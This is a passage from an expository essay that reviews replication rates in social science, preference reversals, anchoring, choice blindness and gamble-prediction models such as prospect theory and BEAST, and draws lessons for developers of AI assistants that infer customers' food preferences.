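Effects would shrink somewhat when retested even if every researcher were honest and careful. The original studies had a median of 206 participants. In a study of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. If many teams run studies of that size to look for a true correlation of 0.10, about three in ten will get a significant result by luck, and their average correlation will be about 0.18. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will think the effect is nearly twice its real size. Tyner and colleagues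 estimate that 90 per cent of the claims in such papers are significant, which suggests selective publication of this kind. They also mention unreliable measures and research practices that inflate positive results.

### Why the success rate depends on the criterion

Tyner and colleagues judged replications by thirteen criteria, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent depending on the criterion. A hypothetical pair of studies with SCORE's median figures shows why the criterion matters. The correlation is 0.25 among 206 people in the original and 0.10 among 545 in the replication. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.12 to 0.37 for the original and from 0.02 to 0.18 for the replication.

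| Criterion | SCORE papers that passed | Would the invented pair pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | 75% | Yes |
| The replication is not clearly below an effect the original could have detected one time in three | 69% | Yes |
| The replication falls within the range predicted from the original, allowing for error in both | 51% | Yes, narrowly |
| The replication is significant and in the same direction | 49% | Yes |
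| The replication's estimate lies inside the original's interval | 39% | No |
| The original's estimate lies inside the replication's interval | 29% | No |

Combining the studies is the most generous criterion because it counts the original evidence again, and that evidence was selected for being positive. The interval criteria are strict because they test whether the two studies agree on the size of the effect, so a replication can fail by finding a larger effect as well as a smaller one. A researcher who wants to know whether self-control matters at all could reasonably call the invented replication a success, but a developer who had used 0.25 in a forecasting model should call it a failure.

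### Predicting which findings will replicate

Replications are slow and expensive, so SCORE also tested whether people could predict which claims would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two methods. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets that paid out according to whether a claim replicated, and the organisers used the prices as forecasts. In repliCATS, participants discussed each claim in groups and the organisers combined their estimates. When checked against 37 replications, the markets' forecasts were right 73 per cent of the time and the groups' 68 per cent, each with a margin of error of about 15 points. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, either method would score the first higher about three times in four.

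Three automated systems, one of which replaced the human traders with software bots, did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems imitated the spread of expert opinion modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not. Nosek told The New York Times that the AI was picking up "some kind of signal" but was not accurate enough to use on its own. SCORE began in 2019, and these systems used specialised methods such as simulated markets and knowledge graphs, so their failure is weak evidence about what the best current language models could do.

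The Center for Open Science reports that measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a developer cannot assume that a paper with tidy data and working code will replicate.

### What replication leaves open

SCORE covers papers published between 2009 and 2018. Many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code, so newer work may hold up better. The audit left out qualitative research and claims that an effect was absent, so its success rate does not apply to them. One failed replication does not prove a claim false, because the new team may have been unlucky or may have changed something that mattered.

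A finding can also replicate every time and still have the wrong explanation. If long working hours leave people no time to cook and also make them feel undisciplined, surveys will keep finding that people who report low self-control eat more takeaway, even if low self-control isn't the cause.

In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists make claims about people in general from samples that are mostly Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96 per cent of study participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12 per cent of the world's population. Even the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, varies greatly in strength between societies. A finding could therefore replicate perfectly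 among American students and still fail for an AI assistant's users in Delhi.

The same problem arises with the materials researchers show participants. Tyner and colleagues describe a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

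The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) that researchers often test one or two stimuli and then state a conclusion about the whole category, while their statistics account only for the choice of participants. Suppose a developer sends one reminder to half of 100,000 customers, and 3 percentage points more of them cook than in the other half. The error from the choice of customers is about 0.3 points. But if the effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, the error in estimating the effect of reminders in general is about 3 points, and adding customers will not reduce it. Spreading the same customers over 20 wordings would reduce it to about 0.7.

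Daniël Lakens, Duygu Uygun Tunç and Mehmet Necip Tunç argue against Yarkoni in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022). They say nobody can define every possible way to measure or produce something like self-control, so researchers cannot sample from the full set as his approach requires. They also think scientists already have sound ways to evaluate a broad claim, including trying to falsify it. The objection is fair for theories about abstract concepts, but it has less force for our developer, who can list the reminders the assistant might send and test many of them.

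### Building published biases into an assistant

On SCORE's figures, a bias chosen at random from a journal has about an even chance of failing to replicate, and the typical effect is less than half the published size. Developers who program "known biases" from the literature into a model of customers to make it realistic may therefore include some that don't replicate and make others too strong.

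Overstated correlations add up when a model combines several predictors. Suppose an assistant uses ten published predictors of takeaway orders, each with a correlation of 0.25 and, for simplicity, unrelated to the others. Together they should explain 62.5 per cent of the variance (10 × 0.25²). If the real correlations are 0.10, they explain 10 per cent. The developer would expect a typical error of 2.4 orders a month and get one of 3.8.

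That forecasting error at least becomes visible when the orders come in. An error is harder to spot when the assistant uses a bias to decide what a customer wants. Ego depletion, for example, had an average effect close to zero in the large replication. An assistant built on it might treat every Friday curry as a failure of tired willpower and keep steering the customer back to the resolution they made on Monday. If the customer just likes curry on Fridays, the assistant is wrong to treat the order as a lapse, and the order history alone will not show this.

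## Laboratory experiments on whether people have stable preferences

An assistant that cannot tell from the order history whether the Friday curry is a lapse could ask the customer. But the customer may work out an answer on the spot rather than report an existing preference, and might have answered differently if the question had been worded differently. Psychologists can test this by asking the same person about the same options in two ways. Expected utility theory predicts the same ranking both times, because it assumes that both answers come from one set of underlying values.

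### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | $4, with a 99% chance | $1, with a 1% chance | $3.95 |
| $ bet | $16, with a 33% chance | $2, with a 67% chance | $3.94 |

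The bets are worth almost the same on average, but the P bet is nearly safe and the $ bet has a much bigger prize. In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the P bet should want more money for it than for the $ bet. Yet 127 of the students put the higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet.

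In one of two more experiments, students stated the highest price they would pay for a bet. In the other, they played the bets for real money after long individual instruction. Each percentage below is a share of the times students had chosen the bet in question.

| Experiment | Chose P, priced $ higher | Chose $, priced P higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets, 173 students | 83% | 6% |
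| Buying prices, imaginary bets, 66 students | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets, 14 students | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers would produce some mismatches, but not this many in one direction. Suppose a student truly prefers the P bet with probability *p*, the same in both tasks, and answers wrongly at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. We can then calculate *p*(1 − *p*) from the observed frequencies, which gives 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments. But *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25 for any probability, so random errors of this kind can't fully explain the mismatches.

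Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting number. In the first experiment, selling prices for the $ bets were on average $3.56 above what the bets were worth, while prices for the P bets were 7 cents below. In the buying experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, a relatively larger prize in the $ bet led more students to price it above the P bet but had no effect on which bet they chose. The possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

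Such answers can cost money. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had three times chosen a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over one with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. Yet he finally priced the safer bet at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. If he stuck to all his answers, an experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550, swap it for the safer one he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

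The interviewer described this "money pump" to students who defended their reversals. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change. One student saw the inconsistency and still thought both ways of judging were good enough for betting.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were at fault and reran them in 1979 with tighter controls. They still found reversals, as Collins and James (2015) recount, and concluded that paying people made the effect stronger. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among experienced casino gamblers in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

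### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In the betting experiments, people started from a number that was part of the bet. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used numbers unrelated to the product. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might commit them to a real purchase.

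| Last two digits | Cordless keyboard | Ordinary wine | Belgian chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $16.09 | $8.64 | $9.55 |
| Middle fifth | $29.27 | $12.55 | $12.45 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $27.91 | $20.64 |

The digits explained 10 to 27 per cent of the variance in what students would pay, depending on the product. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

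Ariely and colleagues explain this combination with an example. A student might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Her digits are 25, and she arbitrarily agrees to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. To stay consistent, she must now price both wines at $25 or more, with the rare one higher. Someone who saw only her later answers would find them consistent and could not tell that her prices depended on an arbitrary first answer.

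The researchers used an annoying noise, which has no market price, to rule out the possibility that students just didn't know what a keyboard costs. They played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they required for noises of different lengths, nine times in all. People who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. The difference persisted with repeated experience, even though everyone knew exactly what they would be paid to hear.

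Later experiments found smaller effects or none. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020), 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to set a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls for €5.79. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the asking price by about 2 cents, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

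Social security numbers may have moved valuations when the die did not because participants could take them as a hint about the price. Ioannidis and colleagues compared earlier experiments that used real payments, and found that anchors had an effect only when participants could read the number this way. In one older study, about a third of participants said they had thought their social security number was informative. People who roll a die themselves are unlikely to think this of the result. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) also reports new replications that used random prices without fully explaining their origin to participants, and the effect was sizeable. The table gives the effects as Ioannidis and colleagues calculated them, in standard deviations.

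| Experiment | Source of the number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, noise | A suggested payment | 1.31 |
| Ariely and colleagues, products | Social security number | 0.84 |
| Yoon and colleagues, products | Random, but not fully explained | 0.62 |
| Maniadis and colleagues, noise | A suggested payment | 0.22 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, wine | Participant's own die | 0.09 |

Maniadis, Tufano and List presented their result as a failure to replicate. Uri, Joe and Leif replied in a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the result was entirely consistent with the original. As with the SCORE replications, an estimate can be much smaller than the first one and still be too imprecise to contradict it.

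A much larger review, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, supports the idea that the source of the number matters. It combined 2,601 results on numerical judgments of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which stayed large after correction for publication bias. The effect was weaker or absent when the number was random or when participants had money at stake, and the die experiment had both features.

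The early claim that any number can set what people will pay now looks too strong. Only a few experiments have used openly random numbers so far, but their results are consistent. The more ordinary claim that remains is that people who are unsure what something is worth to them look for clues, and they treat a suggested price as one even when nobody intended it that way.

### Defending a choice one did not make

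A person who cannot put a price on an option may still know which option they picked and why. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked why the participant had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give the participant the rejected face instead.

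Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they mentioned afterwards, they noticed no more than 26 per cent. They noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. They also explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. Others described the face they had chosen, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

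Detection rates vary a good deal with the task. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants caught 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 per cent between sad ones. The rate was 40.5 per cent in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, where the researchers altered people's ratings. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants caught 19 per cent of swaps at once and 61 per cent by the end.

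All these figures depend on people reporting the swaps they notice. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments that measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants chose between pictures on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. Their pupils widened on the swapped trials whether or not they reported a swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice the swap but don't report it, perhaps because they are reluctant to challenge the experimenter.

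That is a serious objection to the original interpretation but doesn't refute it. A widened pupil shows that something surprised the person, but not that they knew the picture was wrong. Some comparisons also included very few people, only 11 in one case. The computer version had no sleight of hand, so the card trick may have fooled a larger share of participants.

Customers who notice a mistake but say nothing are nearly as much of a problem for an AI assistant as those who don't notice. Suppose the assistant orders the wrong curry and then asks the customer why they like that dish. A customer who didn't notice and one who noticed but didn't want to make a fuss might both praise the sauce, and the assistant would then record their praise as evidence of what they want. The praise might even become true. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya,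 Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites findings that people like a rejected option more within seconds of receiving it as their choice.

### Constructed or discovered

Slovic took the betting results to mean that people usually construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that how they construct it depends on the question. Plott later proposed that people have consistent preferences but have to discover them through practice and feedback. In his view, people's first answers in an unfamiliar experiment are mistakes, and researchers should pay more attention to the later ones.

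Good evidence from markets supports Plott's view. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets in a repeated auction where they saw the results straight away. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids generally agreed with their choices.

But Ariely and colleagues would also expect bids and choices to agree if people remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent with them. A better test is to give two groups different starting points and the same practice, and see whether their answers converge. If people are discovering preferences they already had, the starting point should stop mattering. The noise experiment comes close to this test, and the groups' answers stayed apart over nine rounds. Ariely and colleagues also ran an auction version, in which the three lowest bidders had to listen to the noise and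 were paid the fourth-lowest bid. The effect of the starting number lasted there too.

The wine traders in Amsterdam changed their minds in a way that fits neither account neatly. A participant's asking price differed from the average in their trading group by €2.06 before trading and by €1.64 afterwards, and the prices moved towards those of the other traders. If each person had been discovering a private taste for the wine, there would be no reason for their prices to converge. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that the traders may have learned what the bottle would cost in a shop. Alternatively, they may have copied one another.

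Even without practice, nearly everyone ranked the better wine above the ordinary one, whatever their social security number. Lichtenstein and Slovic's pairs of bets were unusually hard to choose between, because they matched the bets in each pair for average value and made each better in a different respect. People would have reversed their preferences far less often if one bet had offered a bigger prize, a better chance of winning and a smaller loss. But the researchers asked for the wine rankings in a single sitting, so we can learn little from them about whether a ranking lasts for several days.

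The experiments most plausibly show that people often know which of two similar things they like better, but much less often know how much of one thing they would give up for another. Our customer surely knows that they prefer curry to plain rice. The assistant most needs to know how much the curry is worth to them against the money, the effort of cooking and the resolution, but they may never have worked that out.

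### Choosing how to ask

If a customer's answer depends on how an AI assistant asks, the assistant's developer has to choose a way of asking, and that choice will favour some answers over others. A customer asked "Curry or an omelette tonight?" will compare the dishes, while one asked "How much extra would you pay for curry?" will start thinking about money. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned in 1971 that attempts to infer people's utilities from either bids or choices "should be regarded with suspicion".

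Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment with two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged the candidates separately preferred the one with the clean record, presumably because it is hard to say whether 1,000 jobs is a lot. People who saw them side by side preferred the one who would bring more jobs. When chatbot developers collect ratings, people who score answers one at a time could likewise favour different answers from people who compare them in pairs, and a system would learn different preferences from each group.

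Developers might prefer to ask people for comparisons because the answers are more consistent. Cox and Grether found fewer reversals when people answered by choosing than when they named prices. But the social security experiment shows that a person's answers can be consistent with each other and still all depend on the same arbitrary starting point.

Correcting for the method afterwards is also difficult. An assistant that asks "Would you pay $30 a week for a meal kit?" has suggested a price, and customers will probably assume it chose that price for a reason. The developer could estimate the average effect by varying the figure at random, but correcting one customer's answer requires knowing how strongly that customer responds to such suggestions. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that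 existing methods cannot measure this reliably.

An assistant can also ask in several ways and tell the customer when the answers conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this in their interviews, and most of the students revised at least one answer. However, the interviewer became more and more directive with students who didn't, so some of the revised answers may reflect her influence as much as the students' own preferences. A chat assistant can raise a conflict many more times than an interviewer can. Its developer would have to decide how often it may do so before accepting that the customer stands by both answers, like the two students who never changed theirs.

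## What contests to predict choices between gambles have shown

People's answers may depend on how a question is asked, but researchers can ask it the same way each time and try to predict the answers. Choices between two gambles are probably the best test because, as in the experiments with moving dots, the experimenter knows exactly what each participant saw and can collect hundreds of answers. A model that cannot predict these choices is very unlikely to predict everyday ones, such as what someone will eat for dinner on Friday.

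### Expected value, expected utility and prospect theory

Suppose someone can take $3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The simplest theory is that people choose the option with the higher expected value, or average winnings. For a gamble with prizes *x*ᵢ and probabilities *p*ᵢ, the expected value is Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The gamble is worth 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200, so the theory predicts that everyone will take it, but most people prefer the sure $3,000.

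Expected utility theory can explain this by replacing each prize with its utility, so the value of a gamble becomes Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ). If utility is the square root of the amount, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The sure $3,000 has a utility of 54.8, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6.

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described pairs of choices that no utility function can explain. In one version, people first choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, then between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. The second choice divides both probabilities by four. This also divides both expected utilities by four, so anyone who preferred the sure $3,000 should prefer the 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried both choices in the 1970s, with prizes in Israeli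 pounds. They found that 80 per cent of participants took the sure 3,000 in the first choice, but 65 per cent took the chance of 4,000 in the second.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, allows for this switch because it gives each probability *p* a weight *w*(*p*) as well as giving each prize *x* a value *v*(*x*). A gamble is then worth Σ *w*(*p*ᵢ)*v*(*x*ᵢ). In a later version they estimated *v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains and *w*(*p*) = *p*^0.61/[*p*^0.61 + (1 − *p*)^0.61]^(1/0.61). A certain prize has a weight of 1, but an 80 per cent chance has a weight of only 0.61. The weights for 25 and 20 per cent are almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.26. Going from certainty to 80 per cent therefore reduces a gamble's value far more than going from 25 to 20 per cent.

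| Theory | $3,000 for certain | 80% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3,000 | **3,200** | 750 | **800** |
| Expected utility (square root) | **54.8** | 50.6 | **13.7** | 12.6 |
| Prospect theory | **1,148** | 898 | 334 | **386** |

Only prospect theory gives the higher score (in bold) in both cases to the option most people chose. It also measures prizes as gains or losses from a starting point, and counts a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion.

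People offered the same pair of gambles do not all choose the same one, so a modeller has to turn the two values, *V*(A) and *V*(B), into the share of people who choose each gamble. A common formula for the share who choose A is 1/(1 + e^(−*η*[*V*(A) − *V*(B)])). When *η* is large, nearly everyone chooses the gamble with the higher value, even if the difference is small. When *η* is close to zero, people split almost evenly whatever the values are.

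### Learning a theory from nearly 10,000 pairs

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. The pairs are part of the public choices13k collection. Earlier researchers had usually proposed a formula for utility and then fitted it to data. Peterson and colleagues instead used neural networks to learn the formulas, restricting each network so that training it searched a whole family of theories.

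One network could learn any utility function, but it had to multiply the utilities by the stated probabilities and add the products, as expected utility theory requires. Another could also learn a weight for each probability, as in prospect theory. The least restricted network could combine the prizes and probabilities of both gambles in any way. The researchers trained the networks on about 9,000 pairs and tested them on the rest.

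| What the model could learn | Pairs in which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| A utility for each prize | 81.41% |
| A utility for each prize and a weight for each probability | 82.33% |
| Anything about the two gambles together | 84.81% |
| A mixture of simple theories, described below | 84.15% |

In 1,000 new pairs of gambles, prospect theory would get about nine more right than expected utility theory, and the unrestricted network about 25 more than prospect theory. None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory on these data. The networks learned curves much like those theorists had drawn by hand, in which each extra amount of money mattered less than the last and unlikely prizes got too much weight, though this overweighting was much smaller than in most earlier work.

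The largest improvement in the unrestricted network's predictions came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Peterson and colleagues found that a gamble's value does depend on the alternative, and more on the alternative's prizes than on its probabilities. Under expected utility theory and prospect theory, $3,000 for certain has the same value whatever the alternative is.

A network with this much freedom predicts well but is hard to understand, so the researchers built a simpler model called a mixture of theories. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one with loss aversion, and two ways of weighting probabilities, one that uses the stated probabilities and one that gives small probabilities too much weight. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the blend of utility functions and probability weightings.

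Suppose a coin toss wins $20 or loses $15. If losses and gains count equally, the toss is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 15 = $2.50. If losses count double, it is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −$5. A blend of 80 per cent of the first value and 20 per cent of the second gives $1, so the person plays. An equal blend gives −$1.25, so the person declines. In the real model, the blend depended mostly on the largest prize, the smallest prize and how much the outcomes varied.

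The mixture predicted almost as well as the unrestricted network. If it is right, loss aversion depends on the kind of choice, so a developer could not measure it once and store it in a customer's profile. The same customer might be very careful about losses in one kind of choice and ignore them in another, and an assistant would need to identify which kind the customer was facing.

### When the network learns the participants' carelessness

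*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas et al., 2024) tested whether these results hold for other people. The choices13k participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, while those in an older and much smaller dataset were students in laboratories at two Israeli universities. If a network has learned how people choose between gambles, it should predict the choices in both datasets.

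Networks trained on either dataset did much worse on the other. When a network was trained on the students' choices, its predictions of the share of people choosing a gamble typically missed by about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems, but by about 17 points on the online ones. (Here and below, a typical miss is the square root of the average squared error.) Training on the much larger online dataset did not prevent a similar loss of accuracy on the laboratory problems.

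The students and the online participants differed most when one gamble *dominated* the other, meaning that it gave at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount and a better chance of reaching some amounts. In 95 per cent of such pairs, between 84 and 100 per cent of the students chose the better gamble. The range for the online participants was 62 to 97 per cent.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers were choosing more carelessly than the students, so they added two kinds of noise to the network trained on the students' choices. In the model that fitted best, 27.6 per cent of the workers guessed at random. The rest chose as the students did but less decisively, with the log-odds of each choice multiplied by 0.62. If 95 per cent of students would choose a gamble (odds of 19 to 1), the model predicts that 86 per cent of the workers who weren't guessing would choose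 it, and 76 per cent of all workers (0.724 × 86 + 0.276 × 50).

Using these two numbers closed more than half of the gap between this network and those trained on the online data. The typical error fell from about 16 points to about 12. However, nobody observed the workers guessing, and the 27.6 per cent is only the figure that made the model fit best. Students in a laboratory aren't always attentive either, so their choices aren't necessarily a better guide to what people want.

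The result weakens the part of the mixture of theories that predicts a fixed share of mistakes whenever one gamble dominates the other. That share may reflect this group of online workers more than people in general. Developers who train an assistant on customers' taps have the same problem, because a customer may order the first curry on the list without reading the rest.

### An open contest

A contest makes it harder for researchers to favour their own theory, because everyone must predict the same unseen choices. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes one called CPC18, the second in a series of choice prediction competitions. The organisers published results for 210 problems and asked teams to predict the choices in 60 more. In some problems, participants weren't told the probabilities of one option, and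 in many they chose repeatedly and saw the results. The full set included 14 classic anomalies, among them the Allais paradox.

The contest received twenty models by its deadline. According to the 2019 account, the only entry that used no psychological theory came sixteenth, and a model with no machine learning came second. The winner combined psychological theory with machine learning, but its lead over second place was too small to rule out luck.

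The organisers scored each model by its *equivalent number of observations*, the number of people whose choices a researcher would have to average to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. Suppose that half of all people would choose gamble A and a model predicts that 60 per cent would. The model's squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. The average choice of *n* people has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0.5/*n* = 0.25/*n*, which equals 0.01 when *n* is 25, so the model is worth 25 observations.

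| CPC18 entry, as reported in 2019 | Place | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Theory combined with machine learning | 1st | 23.7 |
| Best entry with no machine learning | 2nd | 22.7 |
| Only entry with no psychological theory | 16th | 15.2 |

The theory-free entry probably did badly because it had too little data. It had only 210 problems from which to learn how people treat certainty, losses and small chances. One entry is weak evidence, since the team may just have built a poor model, but *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports the same pattern for the earlier contest. A wide range of standard machine-learning methods failed badly there when given only the prizes and probabilities. A neural network did much better after it was trained first to imitate a psychological model on artificial problems, and then on people's choices in the real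 ones. Its average squared error was 24 per cent below the previous best.

### How BEAST works

That psychological model was BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, and the contest winner used it too. A person in BEAST does not calculate utilities. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, give its rule for two fully described gambles. The person chooses A if

[EV(A) − EV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + *e* > 0.

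The first bracket is the difference in expected value. The second comes from a simulated person imagining a few outcomes of each gamble and comparing the averages. The last term, *e*, is random noise, which the model leaves out when one gamble dominates the other. With the settings that *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists for CPC18, each simulated person imagines one to three outcomes, so a single imagined outcome can decide the choice.

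The person can imagine outcomes in four ways. The table shows what each would give on average for the two choices in the Allais example.

| Way of imagining the outcome | $3,000 for certain | 80% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the stated probabilities | 3,000 | 3,200 | 750 | 800 |
| Treat every outcome as equally likely | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
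| Expect the worst | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Notice only whether there is a win (1) or not (0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

In the first choice, three of the four ways favour the sure $3,000, two of them by a wide margin. In the second, expecting the worst no longer favours either gamble, and treating every outcome as equally likely now favours the chance of $4,000. BEAST can therefore produce the Allais switch without weighting probabilities or giving prizes a utility. The model also assumes that people imagine the same luck for both gambles, so they compare a good outcome from one with a good outcome from the other. This makes them sensitive to regret, and it makes the appeal of each gamble depend on the other, as Peterson and colleagues found in their data.

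The winning entry became BEAST-GB, where GB stands for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Its inputs are the problem description, several features based on psychological ideas, and BEAST's forecast. In the 2019 analysis, removing either the features or the forecast made the predictions worse. The winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so machine learning mostly made small corrections to BEAST's forecasts.

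The final article, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues' *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), also tested BEAST-GB on two large datasets beyond the contest. It predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted well in new experimental settings. Peterson and colleagues had found that BEAST alone was less accurate than an unrestricted network once there were thousands of problems to learn from. The newer result suggests that the theory was still useful as a starting point, and that machine learning could correct its faults.

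### Whether the winning theory is the true one

Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*, take the contests as evidence against prospect theory's basic assumptions that people believe the stated probabilities and value each gamble separately. All the best entries in the first contest, and the winner of the second, were based on a model called BEAST. It assumes that people partly distrust the description and rely on whatever worked in situations that seemed similar.

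Erev helped to develop BEAST and to run both contests. The organisers of CPC18 also gave every team a version of BEAST as a starting point, which may be why all seven entries that combined theory with machine learning used it or a close variant. But BEAST also won a more direct comparison on the CPC18 problems with stated probabilities and no feedback. On those problems, BEAST was worth 15.2 observations, while the better of two versions of prospect theory was worth 7.2.

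Prospect theory predicts choices between other gambles better. An earlier comparison of 58 models ranked a version of it first, but left out BEAST because BEAST's predictions require simulation. Agassi and Plonsky added BEAST and a more flexible variant to that comparison. On gambles that involved only gains, the original BEAST did poorly and the variant came tenth. The variant came fifth on gambles that could also lose money. It beat all 58 models on the only two datasets made up entirely of randomly selected gambles, but did worse where researchers had designed the gambles to bring out a particular effect. Both versions also did better at predicting people's choices when the models had no data on those people's earlier choices.

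The choice of test problems therefore affects which theory wins. Random gambles seem fairer if the aim is to predict choices in general, but the people who use an AI assistant don't face random gambles. Businesses design some of the choices they face much as an experimenter would, as when a restaurant puts an expensive meal on the menu to make the next one look cheap.

Winning a prediction contest also does not show that people really imagine a few outcomes and average them, as BEAST assumes, since prospect theory produces the Allais switch through a quite different mechanism. A researcher could distinguish the two models by varying how much participants trust the stated probabilities, which matters only in BEAST.

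### Games against another person

In a strategic game, the outcome depends on another person's choice rather than on chance, as it does in a gamble, so a player also has to predict what the other person will do. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games in which each player had two options.

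Suppose option A gives you 20 points if the other player picks C and 30 if they pick D, while option B gives you 36 or 12 in the same cases. If you expect the other player to choose at random, A is worth 25 on average and B is worth 24, so you choose A. But if C gives the other player more points whatever you do, someone who thinks one step further will expect them to pick C and will choose B.

The standard theory, Nash equilibrium, assumes that each player makes the best reply to the other. The researchers measured how well it did by its *completeness*, which Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, defines as

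(error of a naive guess − error of the theory)/(error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error).

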